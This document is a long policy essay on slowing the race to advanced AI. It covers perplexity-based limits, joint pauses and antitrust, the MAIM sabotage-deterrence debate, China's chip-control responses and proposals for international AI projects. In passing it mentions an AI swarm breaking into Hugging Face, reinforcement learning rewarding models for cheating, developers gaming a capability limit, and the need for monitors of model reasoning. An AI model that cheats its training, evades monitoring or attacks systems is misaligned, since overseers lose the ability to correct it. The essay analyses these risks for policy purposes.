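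The lower speed-up is the better guess for now. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It also concluded that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this unsurprising and grim. However, METR measured progress in capability, and safety research may speed up less because it is harder to check.

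Rivals can use AI to speed up their work too. If they also double their speed, they close a nine-month gap in four and a half months, and a leader that delays for six months falls behind. The size of a lead therefore depends on how soon the nearest rival will catch up, not on how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level.

The table assumes that the leader wants to keep three months in reserve and that its rivals do not speed up.

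| Lead | Longest delay | Work done if AI doubles the speed | Work done at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months |
| 3 months | None | None | None |

Real leads may well be as short as those in the lower rows. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of the race to be far ahead, and Greenblatt's range for the leading company's advantage starts at two months. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, so outsiders can't easily tell who is ahead or by how much.

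A lead in computing power can provide less time than it seems to. If a rival's largest data centre had a tenth of the leader's capacity, a training run that took the leader 100 days would take the rival almost three years.

But the rival may not need as much compute as the leader used. Suppose the leader trained its model 16 months ago, better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, and the rival has obtained the latest ones through a leak. The rival then needs only a quarter of the compute, and its run takes 250 days instead of 1,000. A lead that seems to be years long could therefore shrink to months.

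### Slowing down together

If one company's lead is too short, the obvious remedy is for its rivals to slow down too. In July 2026 employees of the frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down. The letter did not say that anyone should use them yet. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both their companies endorsed the letter. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague.

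The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes an objection from the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of the signatories are employees who could not stop anything, but the objection is fair when applied to the chief executives. They could answer that a company that stops alone loses its lead without making the others any safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this predicament.

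In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He feared that in six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

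In his three-step plan, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted companies to start on common standards without waiting for a law, and that no slowdown should let China overtake.

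Altman and Musk supported the idea, but Musk said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would be a poor substitute for slowing research, because a model kept in-house can still do harm.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting Amodei set the pace. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public, and a common speed limit would tend to preserve its position. This is a good reason to have somebody else draw up the limit, but it does not weaken the case for having one.

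There are several ways to write such a limit. In August the AI Futures Project suggested four for the United States, which Hamamoto summarises:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety work that others can inspect
- a rule that only older models may automate AI research, for example those that finished training at least nine months earlier
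- a maximum level of risk, with outside assessors to decide whether a developer has exceeded it

The shares of compute would be drastic, because they would leave 5% for everything else. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading developers spent about half their compute on AI research and development, and suggested something like 10% instead. An inspector could check how compute was divided from a data centre's records, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe.

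Anthropic has adopted a weak form of the rule about older models. In November it promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. If a company finished a model every four months, a 14-day wait would let its newest model work on the next one for about 106 of the 120 days, while a 90-day wait would leave only 30. Under the nine-month rule, the model doing the research would always be two or three generations old.

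### Limits measured by perplexity

Any common limit needs a measure of how capable a model is. On 22 November Pachocki proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text it has not seen. Engineers take the probability *p* that the model gave to each actual next token and average −ln *p* over the text. This average is the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to the log-perplexity gives the perplexity.

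For example, a model that gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. The table's conversion of OpenAI's figures assumes that the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
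| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Hold a fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Reason usefully in writing |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| The next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Nobody knows |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI better. Better monitoring might require a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Developers would then set another limit and repeat the process. He thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce improvements to training too quickly for safety research to keep up.

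Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed him eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They said the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and they often had to make safety decisions without knowing what standards other companies followed.

A limit on perplexity has a clear advantage over a limit on compute. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a far stronger model without exceeding a compute limit, but the model's perplexity will usually show the improvement. Pachocki admits that a perplexity limit also has several weaknesses. Companies test on different texts, and OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so a rival can't repeat the measurement. Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either, and close to it a tiny improvement might mean a large gain in ability.

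Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it reflects only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason and act. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

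A limit might also be easy to game, because a developer would only have to make its model look less capable, perhaps by excluding text like that used in the test from its training data. And it could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, since gains from it hardly show up in the score. That could be bad for safety, because reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating.

Perplexity would therefore work better as an alarm than as a limit. A sudden fall could trigger outside tests of the finished model's capabilities, and the results could determine whether the developer had to stop. OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside perplexity. But according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki proposed no figure for the first limit and no date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied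 to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would verify it.

### The antitrust problem

Companies that agree to hold back their best products may be breaking the law. American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause resembles the agreements to restrict output that courts condemn most readily. Amodei called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" for this reason, and Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

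An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announce that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. This would probably be enough for sharing test methods. It is less reassuring for a pause, because official guidance doesn't bind the courts, and a customer or a smaller rival could still sue. Judges may also reject a safety defense, as the Supreme Court did in 1978 when an engineers' society argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

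A government-led programme has an advantage in buying time for safety work because Congress could order every frontier developer to slow down, so they wouldn't need to reach an agreement among themselves. More modestly, officials could use the antitrust protection in the Defense Production Act to let developers agree on a pause, if lawyers were satisfied that the protection covered one.

### Whether a leader would slow down

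OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. Leaders may sincerely want to slow down and still release the next model first.

OpenAI and Anthropic have made some real sacrifices. OpenAI's two pauses, in August and September, each lasted less than about two weeks, and Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Global News reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so even a short delay can be useful. But Greenblatt's Plan C calls for a delay of two to nine months, at a time when the company's models have become far more valuable. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of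 the race to slow down by itself, and the 14-day wait supports that view. Anthropic, now a listed company, did less than its chief executive thought advisable.

Voluntary promises can also change before they fall due. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions by the time a model reached the third, including tests to warn that a model was approaching the fourth. When Claude Opus 4 reached the third level in May 2025, the detailed tests were missing. The company told Obsolete, for its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had replaced it. The revision may have been sensible, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on a promise that the other side can revise.

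One market-leading company has said it expects to slow down or pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to Lawfare. A conditional promise like this could overcome companies' fear of stopping alone, but only if somebody can check that the others have slowed down or paused too. Evaluators inside each company could do that by monitoring training jobs and chip use.

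A credible commitment to pause would settle the details before any company has a model ready to launch. For instance, a law could require a six-month pause once outside assessors found that a company's best model could take over most AI research. The same law could let the company resume if a rival came within three months of catching up. Government analysts would have to make that judgement, because they know more about foreign projects and the company would be tempted to exaggerate the competition. The penalty for breaking the rule would need to exceed what a company could earn by being first, so a ban on selling the model would probably work better than a fine.

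This would bind companies but not a government that ran the project itself. Officials who hear that China is catching up will be tempted to cut the pause short, and they can classify their reasons. Congress could set the length of the pause and require a public explanation for ending it early.

Inspectors should watch what a developer does with the time it gains. If safety researchers get no extra chips, or if the engineers who were training the next model spend the pause preparing its training run, the company has rearranged its work without shifting it to safety. Inspectors should also compare the developer's lead over rivals on the first day of the pause and a month later. If the lead has shrunk by much more than a month, rivals have either sped up or stolen something, and the programme has less time than planned.

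## How rival states may respond

A country that is falling behind in AI can speed up its own work, steal the leader's models, threaten the leader or attack it. China could plausibly do all four. Russia has little hope of catching up by itself, so Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Anyone planning a government-led programme therefore has to consider how China and Russia will see it.

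### The case against a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the United States could not hide a project to build superintelligence, because the data centres would be enormous and would give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. Foreign governments would notice the project and have reason to fear both likely outcomes. The United States might keep control of a superintelligence and dominate everyone else as the conquistadors dominated the Aztecs, or it might lose control, which could destroy other countries along with it. A rival that expects either outcome will try to sabotage the project before it is finished.

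Secrecy was imperfect even in the 1940s. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

A safety project could also alarm rival states, at least if it trains very capable models. Success would make them less afraid of a runaway AI, but an AI that Americans can reliably control is also a better weapon, so the project's good intentions won't reassure a rival that worries mainly about American domination.

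Nuclear deterrence offers little comfort, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a simple model. Suppose a nuclear first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy. The attacker gains *V* if it works, suffers damage *D* if it fails, and pays a cost *I* either way. The strike breaks even when π*V* = (1 − π)*D* + *I*, so the prize has to be worth at least

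*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success makes sense for any prize above about 12, but with a 10% chance the prize must exceed 910. Submarines and hidden missiles keep the chance of success low, so waiting is safe. Waiting is unsafe in the paper's model of an AGI race because the country that comes second cannot hit back, and a country that held back still suffers if the leader's AI goes wrong.

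### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues propose to supply the missing deterrent with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which each major power warns the others that it will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to disable an AI project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack.

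"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will sabotage rival AI projects they find threatening, even without an agreement, because large projects are easy to find and fragile. It recommends that governments make this arrangement more stable by telling each other which projects they consider intolerable and agreeing on an escalation ladder that starts with covert interference and rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Governments would also put data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspectors would use AI to help distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run chatbots.

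*Superintelligence Strategy* pairs MAIM with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the models. Deterrence can't do this, because a terrorist with a stolen model has no giant data centre to lose. Competitiveness means making more chips at home, building military drones, welcoming foreign AI scientists and giving AI agents clear legal duties. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, found most of this uncontroversial and concentrated on deterrence.

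The plan's security requirements conflict, because nonproliferation requires tightly guarded laboratories while MAIM requires rivals to be able to see into them and damage them. Delaney accepts that a government which wants MAIM to work should not aim for security level 5. That would be a serious drawback, because spies and criminals could exploit the same weaknesses. It would be better to guard the weights closely and show rivals how much compute the programme uses and for what, if the two sides can agree on a way to check.

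### The four conditions

MAIM can deter a project only if four conditions hold: the rival can see the project, can recognise when it becomes dangerous and can seriously damage it, and the leading state believes the rival would do so. Suppose each condition has an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For an 80% chance that all four hold, each would need a chance of about 95%.

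The conditions are probably not independent. Moving a project underground, for example, makes it harder to see and to damage. If all four always held or failed together, the combined chance would be 80%.

Delaney breaks the problem down differently. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal, but they can be multiplied because each assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

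Rivals can use satellites to find data centres but not better algorithms. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. He also describes a possible false alarm, in which Americans see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it is about to build superintelligence.

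Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of attacking based on spies' reports depends more on good information than other policies do. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that inspections will help. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), finds this circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government can't credibly threaten to punish what it can't detect without them. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and build up from there, which might work but would be slow.

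The main proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs develops the next generation with no people involved. Abecassis objects that this comes very late, perhaps only days or weeks before superintelligence, and that a developer could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying how severe it would have to be, and no one has tested that threshold.

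Deterrence does not need an exact line. But in 2026 AI research began to look like the gradual approach that Abecassis described. AI was writing most of Anthropic's code and probably speeding up its research, but China could not have named the day this became intolerable. Removing the last people from the process would be a sharper change, but hard to see from outside, because the same chips would be running in the same building.

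Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it, because developers can restore a saved copy of the model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he had seen, sabotage slowed both sides' AI but never halted it. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also doubted the threat of physical attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their view that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

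Sabotage could be useful to a rival even if it can't end the project. Mowshowitz wondered what a delay of a few months would achieve, but a rival that is only a few months behind might use the time to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja add that defending against sabotage takes money and effort that would otherwise go into research.

The threat of sabotage might not deter a government from pursuing a project. The RAND researchers pointed out that a government that stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is wrecked, so it might as well try. If a successful project is worth 100 and the rival has a 41% chance of stopping it, a government that goes ahead gains 59 on average, before costs. To cancel out that gain, a government that is stopped would have to lose about 144 more (59 ÷ 0.41), which implies a much wider conflict than the sabotage of a data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja respond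 that a rival would keep escalating if the project continued. That might well deter a cautious government, but it relies on the threat of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects become resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, rivals will have only missiles left to stop them.

Deterrence fails if nobody believes a country would attack, even if it would. Mowshowitz argues that for deterrence to work, each government would have to take superintelligence seriously, know that its rivals do too, and expect them to act. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it, and a bomb is much easier to recognise than a superintelligence.

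Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the leading country can deter rivals from sabotaging it. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They note that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little encouragement to spy on rivals' data centres and prepare attacks on them. This makes covert interference plausible, but it is much weaker evidence that a president would order a missile strike over a training run.

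### Whether threats make war less likely

Many early critics of MAIM, including Wildeford and Delaney, argued that it compares poorly with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja successfully answer part of this criticism. A saboteur does not need to survive a first strike, because it is not retaliating, and it may not matter whether anyone can prove who carried out the sabotage. They also say that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

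More broadly, they argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that superintelligence would create anyway. Mazarr has since proposed an alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and disperse and protect its data centres so that an attack could achieve little. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to reduce the danger of conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

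Mazarr says that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would stand ready to strike first over ambiguous evidence. He and his RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly over a long period, with no single moment when one country can dominate the other. In early 2026 he predicted a series of smaller emergencies, perhaps within months, including AI systems causing harm on their own. The break-in at Hugging Face that July fits his prediction well.

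Resilience would probably make war less likely, but it would not slow AI development. If neither country can stop the other and both invest to keep up, they could lose control of their AI systems without going to war. A promise not to attack might also collapse if progress turned out to be sudden. Mazarr's plan suits people who mainly fear war better than those who want a government-led programme because they fear AI itself.

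The two camps also disagree about how to protect data centres. Mazarr recommends hiding and hardening them, which Hendrycks and Khoja would treat as evidence of hostile intentions if the owner also refused to negotiate. An official who orders such measures can't know which theory a rival's analysts believe, so it would be wise to explain them before the rival detects them.

Delaney thinks the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how good a future shared with China would be compared with one that America dominates. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. Whichever view is right, Delaney recommends research on alignment and on verifying agreements.

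On balance, Hendrycks and Khoja show that even imperfect sabotage could slow a race, but not that governments could safely rely on it, because the weaker the sabotage is, the more the threat depends on escalation. Their warning to the builders of a Manhattan Project still holds despite most of these criticisms, because a programme can provoke an attack even if the attack would be a mistake or would fail.

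### What China is doing

Nothing made public by early December 2026 shows China running a crash programme to build AGI. In March, Kyle Chan wrote in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies talk about AGI less than American ones do, with exceptions such as the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba. Chan told a House committee in April that Beijing cared more about efficient models, wide use of AI, and robots and other physical applications. He put this down partly to government policy and partly to a shortage of compute and capital, so the priorities might change if the shortage eased.

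The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees, arguing that China has combined frontier research and practical uses in a single state-directed project. Some of its evidence comes from company leaders, such as Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a state can direct a broad effort without putting its best chips and researchers into one laboratory. But state direction would make it easier to bring them together quickly if China's leaders became frightened.

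China has a counterpart to the Genesis Mission. On 23 December 2025, a month after the White House announced its programme, China launched an AI system that does scientific research on the national supercomputing network, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026). Like the Genesis Mission, the system is for science, not for building AGI. The timing is weak evidence that China was reacting, since engineers could hardly have built such a system in a month.

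American chip controls are a better test of how China reacts to pressure. Chinese companies got around them by renting American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this route by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, with exemptions for many American companies. Suppliers also need a licence if they know an overseas data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that existing data centres have 90 days to get approval.

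China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, on 24 November, it instead made a concession, extending to 27 January its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to an earlier round of chip controls, and suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The ban gives China strong leverage because the country makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment.

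Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said in Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* that China was being patient but had "many options". China is also trying to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain at home. It has founded a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 37 members by November, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*.

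All of this looks like a trade dispute. A government that expected to lose its independence within a year or two would be unlikely to extend mineral exports to the country responsible. Mazarr reached a similar conclusion from reports that Chinese officials did not seem to think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage was approaching. For now, little public evidence supports the prediction that states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI, though successful covert sabotage would not be public.

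China has other reasons to be patient. President Xi faces a party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations with President Trump. The new rule has also hardly taken effect. Overseas data centres have until about mid-February to get their licences, and by then the suspension of the minerals ban will have expired unless China extends it again.

Chip controls may make a rival more likely to attack an American AI programme. A rival that can stay close behind, or steal what it needs, has little reason to risk a war. Delaney notes that a severe shortage of compute could leave China uncompetitive even with stolen American models. The controls may therefore lengthen the American lead while removing China's safer alternatives to an attack. Officials should weigh this risk, but it isn't a decisive argument against the controls, since a short lead leaves little time for safety work.

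### Signs that a programme is provoking an attack

A programme is likely to see some of these changes before a serious attack:

| What officials notice | What it may mean | A more innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese leaders call American AI a threat to national survival, not just an abuse of trade rules | They have accepted the main premise of the case for sabotage | They are talking to an audience at home |
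| Intruders who used to copy data start interfering with equipment | The rival has moved from stealing to attacking | Criminals want a ransom |
| China moves chips and leading researchers to a few guarded sites, and the researchers stop publishing | It has begun a crash programme | Companies are protecting trade secrets |
| China cancels routine talks about AI | It no longer expects to settle the dispute by negotiation | The two governments have quarrelled over something else |
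| China shields its own data centres and stores spare parts | It expects retaliation for something | It fears an American attack |

Any one of these changes means little by itself, and the last has an innocent explanation that is also bad news. Analysts should check whether the changes come after the programme's announcements. If China gathers its researchers a month after an American official promises to win the race, that promise may have done more harm than the programme's research.

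Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so decides to attack first. Some signs of this spiral appear at home, and managers should worry if colleagues start citing a rival's defensive measures as a reason to speed up, or if military planners ask for permission to act on unconfirmed reports. Managers should also have analysts outside the programme regularly describe how it looks from Beijing, because people who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume everyone else knows it too.

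If several signs appear together, the programme can postpone its next large training run and tell the rival why. The delay reduces the programme's lead somewhat, so its leaders should decide in advance how many weeks they would give up to prevent a war.

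## Sharing a programme with allies and rivals

A government that postpones a training run and tells its rival why has already begun to share its programme. It could also share access, profits, voting rights or even the models with allies, rivals or both.

Aschenbrenner wanted democracies to form a close coalition and offer benefits to everyone else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a jointly owned project led by the United States and eight other democracies. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, which begins with a deal between the United States and China that lets companies keep developing AI under a shared limit.

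| | Aschenbrenner's coalition | Forethought's project | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The US and close allies, with an outer circle of other countries | Nine democracies as founders. Others, including China, can buy in | The US and China first, then most of the world |
| Votes | Not worked out | In proportion to shares, with 52% for the US | The two powers set the limit together, and the rest mostly observe |
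| Who holds the weights | Not worked out, presumably the American project | The project, in encrypted pieces spread among the founders | The companies, inside inspected data centres |
| What outsiders get | Peaceful uses of AI and a promise not to attack them | Access to models, trade and part of a 10% stake | Access, data centres on their soil and a share of the wealth |
| Enforcement | Loss of the benefits | Exclusion from AI-related trade | Inspection, and computers placed where the other side can destroy them |

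### Aschenbrenner's two circles

In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill met in Quebec and secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. Neither would use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. Aschenbrenner wanted a similar agreement for superintelligence. His inner circle would include Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters; Japan and South Korea, which are important for making chips; and other democratic allies with useful industries.

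He modelled the outer circle on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to make weapons with it. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence widely, even with some countries that aren't democracies, and promise not to use superintelligence to attack them. In return, those countries would give up any superintelligence projects of their own and accept limits on dangerous uses.

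Both precedents led to problems. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, when few of its members knew about the Quebec Agreement, and Britain then built its own bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied research reactor that used American heavy water. An inner circle would therefore need a treaty approved by Congress. The outer circle might work better for AI than for reactors, because the owner of a hosted model can cut off a country that breaks its promise.

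That same power worries allies. The June 2026 order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market also cut them off, and according to Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, officials in Washington had not seriously considered the effect on them. Leicht argues that if frontier AI really decides who has power, and America stays this unpredictable, a reasonable country will want its own frontier model. He has doubts about both conditions and would rather see allies bargain for access. But an ally that gave up its own project in exchange for American AI would be taking a considerable risk unless the agreement guaranteed supply. The June order can't have made it easier to form the coalition that Dubach had found missing in May.

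### Forethought's jointly owned project

Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, models its draft treaty on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States was the largest shareholder, and governments negotiated permanent terms later. Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, with members replacing it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

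The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is left out to make it easier for China to join later, a strange omission because the project would depend on chips from Taiwan's TSMC.

The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need its approval for any other run above 10²⁷ operations, and would have to let inspectors check that the resulting model could not do much to automate AI research. The project could change the threshold, and would have to do so often. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, a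 developer would need only an eighth as much after two years.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Countries in good standing would get 10%, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Only countries would vote. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes.

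Forethought's main proposal also requires two thirds of the founders to consent to major decisions, but its draft treaty leaves this out. The requirement would let any four of the nine founders block the United States. Under the draft treaty, the United States might be able to make major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, it would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Allies who joined for a say in major decisions should insist on the founder consent requirement.

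Some of the safeguards are physical. The project would encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founding countries, at least two thirds of which would have to agree to unlock them. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the Americans tried to seize everything once AGI was ready. These ideas depend on unproven hardware. A model has to be unlocked before anyone can run it, and a host government could copy it then unless the chips kept the weights sealed inside. A hostile spy could also try to reach the kill switches through any of the nine founding governments.

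Non-member countries that gave up frontier training and did not attack the members could buy restricted access to the models cheaply, trade in AI products, and share the 10% stake. Half of the stake would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get a stake of only about 0.9% if every country qualified. Countries that refused the terms would lose all AI-related trade.

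Forethought compares its project with three alternatives:

| Alternative | Why a joint project might be better | Why it might be worse |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Allies make an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely, and pooled resources may give a longer lead | More bureaucracy, and more places for spies to get in |
| Regulated companies | Less racing, more time for safety work and better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
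| A UN project | Easier to agree on, with no veto in the Security Council and fewer concessions to authoritarian states | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

Forethought tentatively prefers the joint project, and is more confident that somebody should work out the details before a crisis. The case for preferring it to a US project is convincing, because nine governments would find it harder than one to hide an abuse of power. China is a bigger problem, because a project several times larger than any other, with no Chinese founder, could provoke the same sabotage as an American one.

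Forethought also accepts that bigger training runs would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for being able to pause and resume the project. People who mainly want time for safety research should accept that trade only if the treaty specifies when the project must stop.

Washington might not accept even a majority share. Forethought hopes that shared costs, foreign talent and priority access to chips would appeal to it. Allies could also threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets or build a rival project. Those threats sound far-fetched today, but might not if allies believed that an American superintelligence was a year away and would leave them powerless.

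### Plan A, step by step

In Plan A the United States and China agree in 2029 to pause the development of new models, while people go on using existing ones. By 2030 most other countries have joined a consortium, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*. The plan has to work even if both sides cheat whenever they can. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario but speaks only for himself, explains most of the steps:

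1. Control new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments tell them to supply licensed customers only, and auditors from both countries check that they do.
2. Find existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide. Investigators trace the others through the manufacturers' sales records.
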